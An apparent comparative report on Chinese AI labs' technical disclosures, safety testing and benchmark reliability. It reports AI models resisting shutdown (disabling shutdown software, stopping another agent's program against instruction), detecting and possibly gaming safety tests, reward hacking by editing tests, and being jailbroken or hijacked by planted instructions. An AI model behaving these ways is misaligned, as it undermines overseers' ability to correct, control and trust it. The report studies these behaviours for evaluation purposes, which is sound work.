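M1's most instructive fault came from rounding. Reinforcement learning for a language model uses two programs. One generates answers quickly, and the other calculates how to adjust the model. Both compute a probability for each token in an answer, and the training method uses the ratio between them:

r = p(training) / p(generation)

Before any update, the two programs contain the same model, so r should equal 1, but for M1 the probabilities differed noticeably. The training method treated rounding errors as changes in the model, and the reward stopped growing.

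MiniMax diagnosed the problem by plotting each token's two probabilities against each other. The points should have fallen on a diagonal line, but they were scattered around it. MiniMax then compared the two programs layer by layer and found that most of the error came from very large values in the output layer.

Large values matter because rounding errors grow with them. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, the numbers between 32 and 64 are spaced 0.25 apart, so rounding can shift a score by up to 0.125. A model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential function, so that shift could change one token's odds against another by about 13% (e^0.125 ≈ 1.13). In the 32-bit format FP32, the spacing in the same range is only about 0.000004. These numbers are illustrative, not MiniMax's.

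MiniMax switched only the output layer to FP32. The correlation between the two sets of probabilities rose from somewhere above 0.9 to above 0.99 and stayed there, and the reward began to increase. Other teams can reuse the fix, and they can make the same plot without any new training. Smaller conventional models did not have the problem, so a team that tested only those would have missed it.

Later papers propose other remedies for the same kind of mismatch. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) favors a different 16-bit format. *Beyond Precision* (2026), which cites the M1 report, treats the mismatch as an optimization problem and adjusts the learning rate. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* appeared in October 2026, more than a year after MiniMax described the problem.

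M1 also suffered from a default setting in a widely used training library. The Adam optimizer, which decides how far to move each parameter, divides by a measure of the recent gradients (the signals for how to change the parameters) plus a small constant ε. For a steady gradient g, the size of the step is roughly proportional to

|g| / (|g| + ε)

Most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴, but the library's default ε was 10⁻⁸. With that default, a gradient of 10⁻¹⁴ produces about a millionth of the intended step. MiniMax set ε to 10⁻¹⁵, which raises the step to about 91% of its intended size. It published this value and the range of M1's gradients, so other teams can check whether they have the same problem.

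*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), Ant's report on Ling 2.0, covers another source of rounding error, training with 8-bit numbers. Ant built a system that monitors every layer for signs of trouble. Over 900 billion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of that of a higher-precision run. The report describes a success more than it admits a weakness, since it gives no example of a fault that the system caught.

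*Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, describes a worse experience. The developers switched their smaller model to 8-bit numbers late in pretraining, which made training 26.3% faster. Training looked stable for 300 billion tokens, but then the loss rose substantially and they went back to the state before the switch. The discarded training would have taken about 9,500 GPU-hours at the reported speed. Ant's comparison lasted three times as long, but it covers less than 5% of the 20 trillion tokens used for Ling 2.0.

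Mixed hardware can also cause trouble, because different chips may not produce identical results. Ant published scores for two versions of Ling-Plus, one trained on the chip it calls device A and one on device D. The two versions score within one point of each other on 18 of 22 benchmarks. The largest gap, 6.7 points on AIME 2024, amounts to two of the 30 questions. The finished models are therefore very similar, though the scores don't show how much work it took to make them so.

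Meituan reports losing about 11 hours in a month of training LongCat-Flash, a rare example of a technology giant quantifying its faults. The figure would be more useful to other teams if Meituan broke it down by cause, such as broken chips, network failures and software errors.

### Weaknesses of the finished models

Tencent warned on the Hy4 preview card that the model can take longer than necessary on complex questions and may check its answers too much, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent releases new open-source AI model for coding, research tasks* (2026). Users would also want to know how often this happens and how many extra tokens it uses.

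DeepSeek has reported a similar weakness in several models. It wrote that R1 sometimes overthinks simple questions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) says that V3.2 typically needs longer answers to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro. DeepSeek staff also mentioned occasional overthinking in V4. Evidently, both giants and startups have this problem, and it has persisted after being disclosed.

DeepSeek has since reduced or fixed other weaknesses it reported. It wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that V3 trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on engineering tasks, and later that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines. V4 can search the web and run programs, and it roughly matches Claude Opus 4.6 on one common software-engineering benchmark. Comparing the limitations a company lists across several reports shows which problems it later fixed.

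DeepSeek warns that R1 performs worse when a prompt includes worked examples, and recommends describing the problem directly. It attributes V3.2's gaps in general knowledge to training with less compute than the leading closed models. DeepSeek doesn't give a figure for the compute, which would have made this candid explanation more useful.

The V4 report is more specific about weaknesses than most. DeepSeek says the model is less good at condensing long texts, sometimes ignores formatting instructions and makes unattractive slides. Claude Opus 4.5 beat it by 52.0% to 45.9% in human-style comparisons on the hardest writing prompts. In a survey of 85 DeepSeek developers and researchers, fewer than 9% said V4-Pro was not ready to be their main coding model. Employees are likely to be generous about their own company's product, but they also said the model made trivial mistakes and misread instructions.

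Some weaknesses appear only in the tables. R1-Zero, the experimental model trained purely by reinforcement learning, scored 88.1% on a Chinese mathematics olympiad, while the finished R1 scored 78.8%. R1 also scored lower on a graduate-level science test, with 71.5% to R1-Zero's 75.8%. The extra training made R1 much easier to read and better at following instructions, but weakened it somewhat in these areas.

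### When and where developers admit failures

Developers usually describe training faults after they have fixed them. The accounts of M1's rounding error and Ant's unstable output layer both include the fix, which lets each company present the fault as an engineering achievement. V4's training spikes are a partial exception, since DeepSeek could control them but not explain them.

DeepSeek also discloses a problem that it reduced but did not solve. When it trained R1 for too long on a model's judgments of helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. It therefore used those judgments only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage. It says the wider problem of how to reliably reward tasks such as writing remains an open challenge.

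MiniMax's account of attention suggests that timing matters as well. The post appeared after the company had released two models with the more efficient design and switched to another. Admitting a weakness in an old design is easier than admitting one in a model that customers are about to buy. Some admissions come sooner, though. In *MiniMax-01* (2025), the company wrote that its first version of lightning attention was unsuitable for practical use, then described how it had made the method faster.

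MiniMax accidentally left code for sliding-window attention in the public release of M2, and people asked why the finished model didn't use it, which prompted part of the post. In *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the version on the company's website, Sun describes writing it after answering the same question many times. The post came out about seven months before the technical report on the M2 series and was franker about what MiniMax still didn't know. The report added the measurements.

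Frank accounts of failure appear in technical reports as well as blogs. DeepSeek described V4's spikes in the main text of its report. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* cites R1's failed attempts as section 4.2, but the revised report puts them in an appendix, where a hurried reader could miss them.

At least five of the 21 documents in the comparison set contain an admission of a failure or weakness: the reports on DeepSeek-V3, R1, V4, MiniMax-M1 and LongCat-Flash. The other 16 have not been scored for admissions, so there is no reliable count of documents without one. Four of the five reports come from startups and one from a giant, but this is not evidence that startups are franker, because most of the unscored documents come from giants.

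Counting only one or two documents per company would miss a lot. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) cites separate Meituan reports on the reasoning versions of LongCat-Flash. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) lists Ant's June 2026 technical report on Ling 2.6, which is newer than the Ling 2.5 card in the comparison set. Even a search of every report would probably miss the worst failures, because a company that abandons a model before release has little reason to write a report about it.

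## What do the reports say about safety testing, and what do outside tests show?

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety results for specific models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It found model-specific safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine of the 31 had these results by launch day. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some statement about safety but no model-specific results.

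The count covers nine developers, six of which are among the nine companies compared here. It leaves out Ant, Xiaomi and Meituan and includes Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), which makes the GLM models. Its single total can't show whether giants or startups publish more. Counting every release is also a harsh measure, because a company that releases one model in ten sizes and publishes safety results only for the largest would score 10%. The count ended two months before Tencent published its system card for Hy4.

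Safety tests come in two main kinds. A content-safety test usually puts prohibited requests to a model and counts how often it refuses. A frontier-risk test measures what a model can do, such as break into a computer network, or how it behaves under pressure, such as when someone is about to shut it down. Good results on one kind are weak evidence about the other. A chatbot could refuse every question about hacking and still attack a server when a program gives it tools and a target.

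### What the companies publish

Published safety results exist for at least four models in the comparison set: LongCat-Flash and Hy4 from the giants, and DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 from the startups. The other documents have not been scored on this point, so they should not be counted as lacking safety results.

DeepSeek's account of R1 is the fullest from a startup, but it came late. The January 2025 report has no table of safety results, although DeepSeek had evidently done safety training by then. DeepSeek writes in the report that R1 scored below V3 on a Chinese test of short factual questions because safety training had made it refuse some of them, and that R1 would have scored above 70% without that training.

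DeepSeek published the results in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. It compared R1 with other companies' models on public safety tests and on its own set of 1,120 Chinese and English questions covering 28 kinds of harmful content. It also tested R1 in many other languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. DeepSeek rated R1 alone as moderately safe, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and as considerably safer when the company's risk-control system was running. That system searches conversations for keywords and sends suspicious conversations to a language model for review.

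DeepSeek's own app includes the screening, but people who download the weights get only the model and have to set up their own, so the lower rating is the relevant one for them. DeepSeek openly warns that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that further training can remove a public model's protections. The published scores measure what R1 will say, not what it could do as an agent with tools.

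Moonshot's tests of Kimi K2 are narrower. The company used Promptfoo, an open-source program that automatically generates attacks, and reported how often K2 and other open models passed in five areas: harmful content, crime, misinformation, privacy and security. The attacks ranged from plain requests to conversations that gradually lead to the forbidden question. Meituan reports one score for LongCat-Flash in each of four areas with almost the same names, omitting security, so readers can't see how well the model resists more elaborate attacks.

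Tencent's system card for Hy4 is probably the fullest account of safety testing from a technology giant, since it is the only document in the comparison set devoted mainly to safety. Tencent published it 16 days after the model came into use, which is late by SemiAnalysis's standard, but on the same day as the weights, so it was available in time for people who wanted to download Hy4.

### What Chinese rules require

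Chinese companies have to do some testing whether or not they publish the results. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

The national standards committee TC260 spelled out the assessment in a February 2024 technical document, much of which later became a national standard. The document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive uses such as medicine. The developer must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, put at least 1,000 of them to the model, and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of those.

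In two further tests, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. The second threshold stops a developer from passing by making the model refuse everything that sounds political.

The regulator publishes the company name and filing number of each service that has completed the filing, but not the test results. A filing number therefore shows that a service met the threshold, but not whether its pass rate was 91% or 99%. The duty to file also applies only to services offered to the public in China. Posting weights for developers outside China to download doesn't count as such a service, so a filing for a company's Chinese app may not be evidence of how its downloaded model behaves.

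The 31 risks don't include helping with cyberattacks, deceiving an operator or resisting shutdown. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of a large AI conference in Shanghai, says that regulators still concentrate on information security and political content. It describes laboratories, institutes and standards bodies sharing the work of evaluating models, with none clearly in charge. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the most capable of these, but Triolo found little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's model before release.

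Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who directs an institute of AI governance in Beijing, has described the same gap. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), she explained that the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The rules rely mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government".

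China's rules may be moving toward frontier risks. AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reported that TC260 set up a working group on AI safety in March 2026 and that its chair, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for anticipating such risks. In April the industry ministry and nine other institutions issued rules requiring companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects, according to the newsletter's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had begun building a state-led safety benchmark. Earlier, in 2025, the revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, AI Safety in China noted.

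### What the companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, announced them. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these commitments with those that 16 companies, only one of them Chinese, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

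Both sets of signatories promised to red-team their models for severe threats, be open about what the models can and can't do, and build internal structures for safety. The Seoul signatories also promised to set limits in advance and decide what they would do if a model crossed one. The Chinese text has no commitment that specific, but it goes further on data security and includes a line on safety measures for open-source releases.

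DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments, but whether the other eight companies did is unconfirmed. DeepSeek has since kept part of its promise by listing the limitations of several models and publishing the R1 safety tests. It is harder to believe that it kept the part about severe threats. When the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July, DeepSeek had not published a safety framework, which describes the dangerous abilities a company looks for and what it does when it finds them. This doesn't break the commitments as Singer describes them, since the signatories didn't promise to set limits in advance. But if DeepSeek had red-teamed its models for severe threats and meant to be open about them, it could have published at least a summary of that testing.

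Thirteen Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments, on the safety of AI agents, in February 2026, AI Safety in China reports.

### Changes at ByteDance, Moonshot and DeepSeek

ByteDance has set up a top-level department for AI data and safety, on the same level as its research arm Seed, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming, leads it. The department grew out of a data team founded in 2023, and TechNode lists its tasks as finding data, generating synthetic data, cleaning it, setting standards and evaluating quality. This work can make a model safer, for instance by keeping dangerous material out of training, but it mostly doesn't involve testing finished models, so the new department is weak evidence that ByteDance will publish more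 safety results.

AI Safety in China reported in late October 2026 that Moonshot had placed limits on cyber offense in Kimi. In July, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Moonshot was responding to that finding. The July tests came before the new limits, so they can't show whether the limits work. Limits on Moonshot's own service would not affect copies of K3 that people had already downloaded.

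DeepSeek's change concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might edit the tests so that its faulty program passes. DeepSeek had already encountered a milder form when it rewarded R1 for helpfulness. Another October issue of AI Safety in China covered the company's measures against reward hacking in agents. Developers have commercial as well as safety reasons to work on this, since customers don't want an agent that fakes its results.

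### Which companies have outsiders tested?

Six organizations ran the outside tests in the table below. CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory are Chinese state-backed institutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) test models for their governments. Neo Research is a safety laboratory in Singapore, and Fangcun AI is a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University.

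| Company | Model | Tester | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Hunyuan-A13B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | frontier risks |
| ByteDance | Seed-OSS-36B, Doubao Seed 1.8 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | frontier risks |
| Baidu, Ant, Xiaomi, Meituan | none named | – | – |
| DeepSeek | R1 | CAICT with Ant | sensitive content in reasoning |
| DeepSeek | two models | CAICT | security of coding models |
| DeepSeek | R1 and V3.1 versions | CAISI | security, censorship, capability |
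| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Neo Research | awareness of tests, jailbreaks |
| DeepSeek | V4.1 Flash | Fangcun AI | conduct of agents |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | Shanghai AI Laboratory | frontier risks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | Neo Research | awareness of tests, jailbreaks |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | cyberattacks |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.1 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | frontier risks |

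The table includes models from all three startups but only two of the six giants, Tencent and ByteDance, and neither giant's 2026 flagship. Tencent's listed model, Hunyuan-A13B, is the smaller of its two 2025 models, and ByteDance's, Doubao Seed 1.8, came out about two months before Seed 2.0. The list of named models is probably incomplete. CAICT withholds most companies' names, and the table omits Concordia AI's risk monitor, so either could cover more of the giants.

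Outside tests have found more problems in the startups' models partly because more people have tested them. Company secrecy doesn't explain most of this gap, since anyone can download LongCat-Flash, ERNIE 4.5, Ling 2.0 or MiMo-7B and test it without permission. Testers have limited time and seem to choose the models that attract the most attention, which in 2025 and 2026 were often DeepSeek's and Moonshot's.

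### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found that they trailed American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. When tested with a common jailbreak, R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. In another test, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given, an attack called agent hijacking.

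The jailbreak result fits DeepSeek's own account, which rated R1 alone as much less safe than R1 with its screening system. CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI, and its press release also raises censorship and national security. Its test results deserve more trust than its framing, particularly because DeepSeek's weights are public and others can repeat the tests.

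CAISI's findings on Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and on DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 are mainly about capability rather than safeguards. A high score in cyber offense, however, is itself a risk.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two such tests. One, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and measures how far it gets toward a working attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model on cyber tasks. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

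The second test is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best models succeeded six and seven times. Ten attempts are too few to measure K3's success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even reliable success would not show that K3 could break into a well-guarded company.

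The testers switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full ability. The scores therefore compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. This matters more for K3 than for a closed model because Moonshot was about to release the weights. CAISI says in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

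### How models behave when they suspect a test

A safety test is less informative if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Neo Research put several models into fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation, adapted from a test by Anthropic, and measured how often each model showed awareness of being tested. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39% and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at nearly 80%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had scored close to zero only months before.

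Neo's researchers attributed DeepSeek V4 Pro's low score of 17% to weaker reasoning, so it doesn't count in the model's favor. V4 Pro sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional. K2.6's 60% doesn't prove bad intent either. The Next Web describes the figure as the share of cases in which the model recognized the test and adjusted its answers, but a model can notice a test without behaving differently because of it. To find out whether noticing changes the model's conduct, a tester would have to vary how realistic the same scenario is and compare the results.

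The order was reversed on jailbreaks. "Do Anything Now", a three-year-old prompt that tells a model to ignore its safety training, worked on V4 Pro but not on K2.6. Such an old and widely known attack is among the easiest to test for before release, so the result suggests that DeepSeek either didn't check for it or was willing to release the model anyway.

AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of how DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash behaves as an agent. The model did better than earlier V4 models in scenarios that involved blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut it down. But it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned only that shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when instructed to allow the shutdown.

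Such a large drop from adding one sentence suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its task. Fangcun's researchers similarly wrote that the drive to finish the job can override caution. A developer who deploys the model can easily add that sentence, but many won't know they need to. In a separate long task, the model was told to leave another agent's program alone but stopped it anyway to free up memory, so a direct instruction isn't always enough.

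Fangcun used DeepSeek's public interface and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. It ran its tests between October 4 and 25, but the model came out on October 17, so tests before that date presumably covered previous versions. AsiaOne also reports Fangcun's warning that V4.1 Flash often appeared to detect that it was being tested. The 39% could therefore be too low, if the model behaved better because it detected the test, or too high, if it treated the shutdown as part of a game.

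### What Chinese institutions have found

The Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the broadest frontier-risk tests of the giants' models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 Chinese and American models on cyber offense, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Five of the models come from Tencent, ByteDance, Moonshot and MiniMax, and none come from DeepSeek.

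Two kinds of test measured cyber offense. In one, models searched practice servers for a hidden piece of text. They solved easy and medium problems quickly but consistently failed those that required long planning, and they seldom recovered after a first attempt went wrong. In the other, agents attacked 32 simulated environments without human help. The self-replication test checked whether a model could install a working copy of itself on another machine, and a new version of the test added a threat to terminate the model.

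Liu and colleagues found that when only 1% to 5% of the training examples were flawed, a model became dishonest on unrelated subjects too. Because developers don't disclose their data mixtures, outsiders can't check whether the post-training data contained such examples. The laboratory also builds its own models, the InternLM series, so it competes with the companies it tests.

CAICT tests more companies but names few of them. In July 2025 it rated the security of 15 coding models: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu. It classed one as a controllable risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. As ChinAI points out, CAICT anonymized most of its results, so the public can't tell whether either high-risk model was DeepSeek's. CAICT also reported that harmful output from an unnamed 2025 Chinese reasoning model tripled when testers tried to provoke it.

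CAICT did name R1 in a joint test with Ant, which found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning. CAICT called this a new type of risk, since a developer that checks only final answers would miss it. Ant helped test another company's model here, but none of the bodies in the table has published a result for Ant's own models. The same CAICT report also describes how Peking University researchers found that certain prompts made R1 reason without stopping. One of these prompts, in full, was "The distance between two paths in a tree".

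In February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, including deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of the year covered only agents that run on phones and other devices. Those agents rarely produced harmful text, but many had trouble refusing unsafe or malicious tasks. AI Safety in China notes that the tests announced for the first half of the year cover only part of the new benchmark, and that it's unclear when CAICT will publish the rest. Companies choose whether to register for these tests, so weaker models may go untested.

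Concordia AI, which isn't state-owned, runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform that evaluates models independently. Its report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. AI Safety in China reported that by August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. The indices can rise even while refusals improve, because they reflect both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Concordia also publishes an annual survey, *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition appeared in July.

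### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on their overall conduct. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains, and asked seven experts to grade the companies. The experts included Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, and David Krueger, who was a founding research director of Britain's AI safety institute.

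DeepSeek received an F, scoring 0.47 on a scale where an A is worth 4, down from a D in the winter 2025 edition. The experts gave it an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks, existential safety, and governance and accountability, and a D− for current harms and for information sharing. xAI in the United States and Mistral in France also failed, and the highest grade was Anthropic's C+.

The safety index does not grade any of the six giants, Moonshot or MiniMax. Among the companies it does grade, Alibaba is again the closest to a Chinese giant. It received a D− with 0.87 points, scoring higher than DeepSeek in four domains, and both companies received an F in the other two. Stanford's transparency index had ranked DeepSeek above Alibaba. The indexes' different criteria help explain this, since Stanford's gave many points for chips, data and architecture, while the safety index covers matters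 such as whistleblower protection, military use and lobbying.

Benchmarks of model behavior belong to just one of the six domains, current harms, where DeepSeek did relatively well, so an F doesn't mean that its models failed a safety test. The F for risk assessment is more relevant here because that domain covers tests of dangerous capabilities, bug bounties and outside testing before release. It suggests that DeepSeek had published little or nothing of that kind for V4 by June. DeepSeek also didn't answer the institute's survey, which let companies describe unpublished work. Z.ai was the only Chinese company that did.

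The Future of Life Institute reports that the experts thought the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected Chinese regulation, not the companies' own leadership. The experts said that leaving existential safety to the government amounts to "complete passivity".

### The reply that companies report to regulators

Defenders of the Chinese developers can answer that a company may test for safety without publishing the results. A company that has put a thousand questions to its chatbot and filed the outcome with the Cyberspace Administration has done safety testing, and may see no reason to repeat it for foreign readers. SemiAnalysis's count is consistent with this, because it covers only what companies published. The R1 case supports the argument, since DeepSeek did its safety training months before it published the results. So do the CAICT tests, whose results the public sees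 mostly without names.

Every company in the comparison that offers a public chatbot in China has to meet the same content-safety thresholds, so if a model report has no content-safety table, the company probably sent the results elsewhere.

That explanation works much less well for frontier risks, because the filing rules don't require cyberattack or shutdown tests. Developers may have run such tests voluntarily, or reported dangerous findings under the looser expectation that Zhang describes, but the evidence suggests otherwise. Graylin and colleagues write that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not as a research priority of their own, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Several people Graylin's group met in Shanghai blamed American chip controls, arguing that developers short of computing power are more likely to cut corners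 on testing.

That last argument is somewhat convincing for a startup that trains one flagship model at a time, but less so for Tencent or ByteDance. It also doesn't explain why a company would withhold results it already has. Publishing a pass rate, unlike publishing the exact questions, wouldn't help people evade the filters. A developer that has already measured refusals for its filing could add the three percentages to its model card in one line.

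## Did the companies' benchmark scores hold up?

Outsiders can test a benchmark score more directly than a claim about training data or chips, because they can run the same benchmark on the same model. On a widely used coding benchmark, independent testers got scores about three to seven points lower than those DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax reported. American models also scored a few points lower when outsiders tested them. None of the six technology giants has a confirmed independent score for the same model and test, so their claims remain unchecked.

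### How much of a gap is noise?

The coding benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, the model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, then writes a fix. The fix counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests.

If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 500) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points. On an unlimited number of similar tasks, the model could plausibly score anywhere from 71% to 79%. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of up to 2.7 points. It is usually smaller when both models attempt the same tasks, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Shorter tests have much larger standard errors, such as 6.5 points for a score of 60% on 57 tasks.

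The benchmark's maintainers tested current models with mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model work only through typed commands, and Willison (2026) listed the top ten in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard from the independent testing company Vals AI, covers the same ten models with the same program. The two sets of scores differ by 2.1 points on average and at most 3.4, perhaps partly because the testers chose different reasoning settings. A gap of two or three points between a company's score and an independent tester's is therefore weak evidence of exaggeration.

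### How an honest score can still mislead

The choice of evaluation harness can change a score by several points. Vals AI ran GPT-5.5 in three harnesses and got 82.6% with mini-swe-agent, 76.4% with OpenAI's own Codex and 76.2% with a product called Factory. The research group Epoch AI says on *SWE-bench Verified*, its page on how it runs the benchmark, that a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026 significantly raised scores. A developer that publishes its best result from several harnesses may be reporting a real score, but a customer with a different setup could easily get a lower one.

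Some developers leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their computers. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI scored GPT-5 on 477 of the 500 tasks. If a model solved 75% of those 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 71.6%. The real effect is probably much smaller. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks and expects this to have almost no effect on scores, because models had already solved 11 of them in other runs.

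Allowing a model several attempts at each task also raises its score. SWE-rebench, a benchmark that collects new tasks from open-source projects every month, publishes both a model's average score over five runs and the share of tasks it solved at least once in those runs. In February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 60.9% and solved 73.7% of the tasks at least once. The lower figure is the relevant one for a user who wants a fix on the first try.

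Publishing only the best complete run has a smaller effect, and readers can't detect it. SWE-rebench warns that this practice overstates a model's ability. Its standard error for V3.2's average over five runs is 1.45 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 3.24 points (1.45 × √5) between individual runs. The best of five runs would on average beat the mean by about 1.16 standard deviations, or 3.8 points.

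Thinking time can affect scores more than any of these. SWE-rebench found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b nearly doubled its score in high-effort mode. On knowledge and reasoning tests, DeepSeek allowed V4 8,000 tokens of context in its quickest mode and 384,000 in its most thorough one. A score from the most thorough mode is a poor guide to how well the model answers when a customer wants a fast, cheap reply.

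The scores that companies list for rivals are another weak point. On its LongCat-2.0 card, Meituan writes that it measured all scores itself "under a unified harness" except those marked with a star. It starred every rival's score on SWE-bench Pro, a different set of coding tasks. LongCat-2.0's lead over GPT-5.5 on that benchmark, 59.5 to 58.6, therefore compares Meituan's own measurement with a score from elsewhere. DeepSeek lists the same figures as Meituan for Gemini 3.1 Pro (54.2) and Claude Opus 4.6 (57.3), so both companies probably took them from the same published source.

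Contamination is harder to rule out. The SWE-bench tasks and their human fixes come from public projects, so a developer that trains on public code may have collected both unintentionally. Outsiders can't check because the reports omit the data mixtures. A model can also look up the human fix during the test, so Epoch AI deletes each project's later history and blocks internet access.

A developer can also train a model for the test without using any of the test's questions, for example by having the model repair thousands of similar faults in similar Python projects. This is ordinary training and may make the model better at programming, but its score can rise faster than its usefulness on other work. The evaluation group METR (2026) compared SWE-bench's automatic grading with project maintainers' decisions and found that the maintainers would not have accepted many of the fixes that passed.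 They would have accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR measured the models against that baseline rather than 100%.

By September 2026, seven models had scored 95% or more in Vals AI's runs, including DeepSeek's August update of V4-Pro at 96.4%. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks contain errors. If an error makes the tests reject a correct fix, a model that had never seen the task should usually fail it, so scores this high may mean that some models have learned which fixes the tests accept. The estimate could also be too high, and a correct fix may still pass on some faulty tasks. The seven models come from both American and Chinese developers, so the scores cast more doubt on the benchmark than on DeepSeek. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

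### Which companies state their settings?

In the comparison set, the DeepSeek-V4 report, the LongCat-2.0 card and the Kimi K3 card each describe how the company ran its tests. The other documents have not been checked for this. In the November audit, only three of the six reports from these companies retested rivals under one setup.

DeepSeek describes its tests in detail in *DeepSeek-V4*. It says it ran coding tasks in its own harness with two tools, one for typed commands and one for editing files. It allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens. The report also gives the wording of its mathematics prompts, including a special prompt that asks V4-Pro for a rigorous proof in its most thorough mode. Another team could come close to repeating these tests, although the harness is internal.

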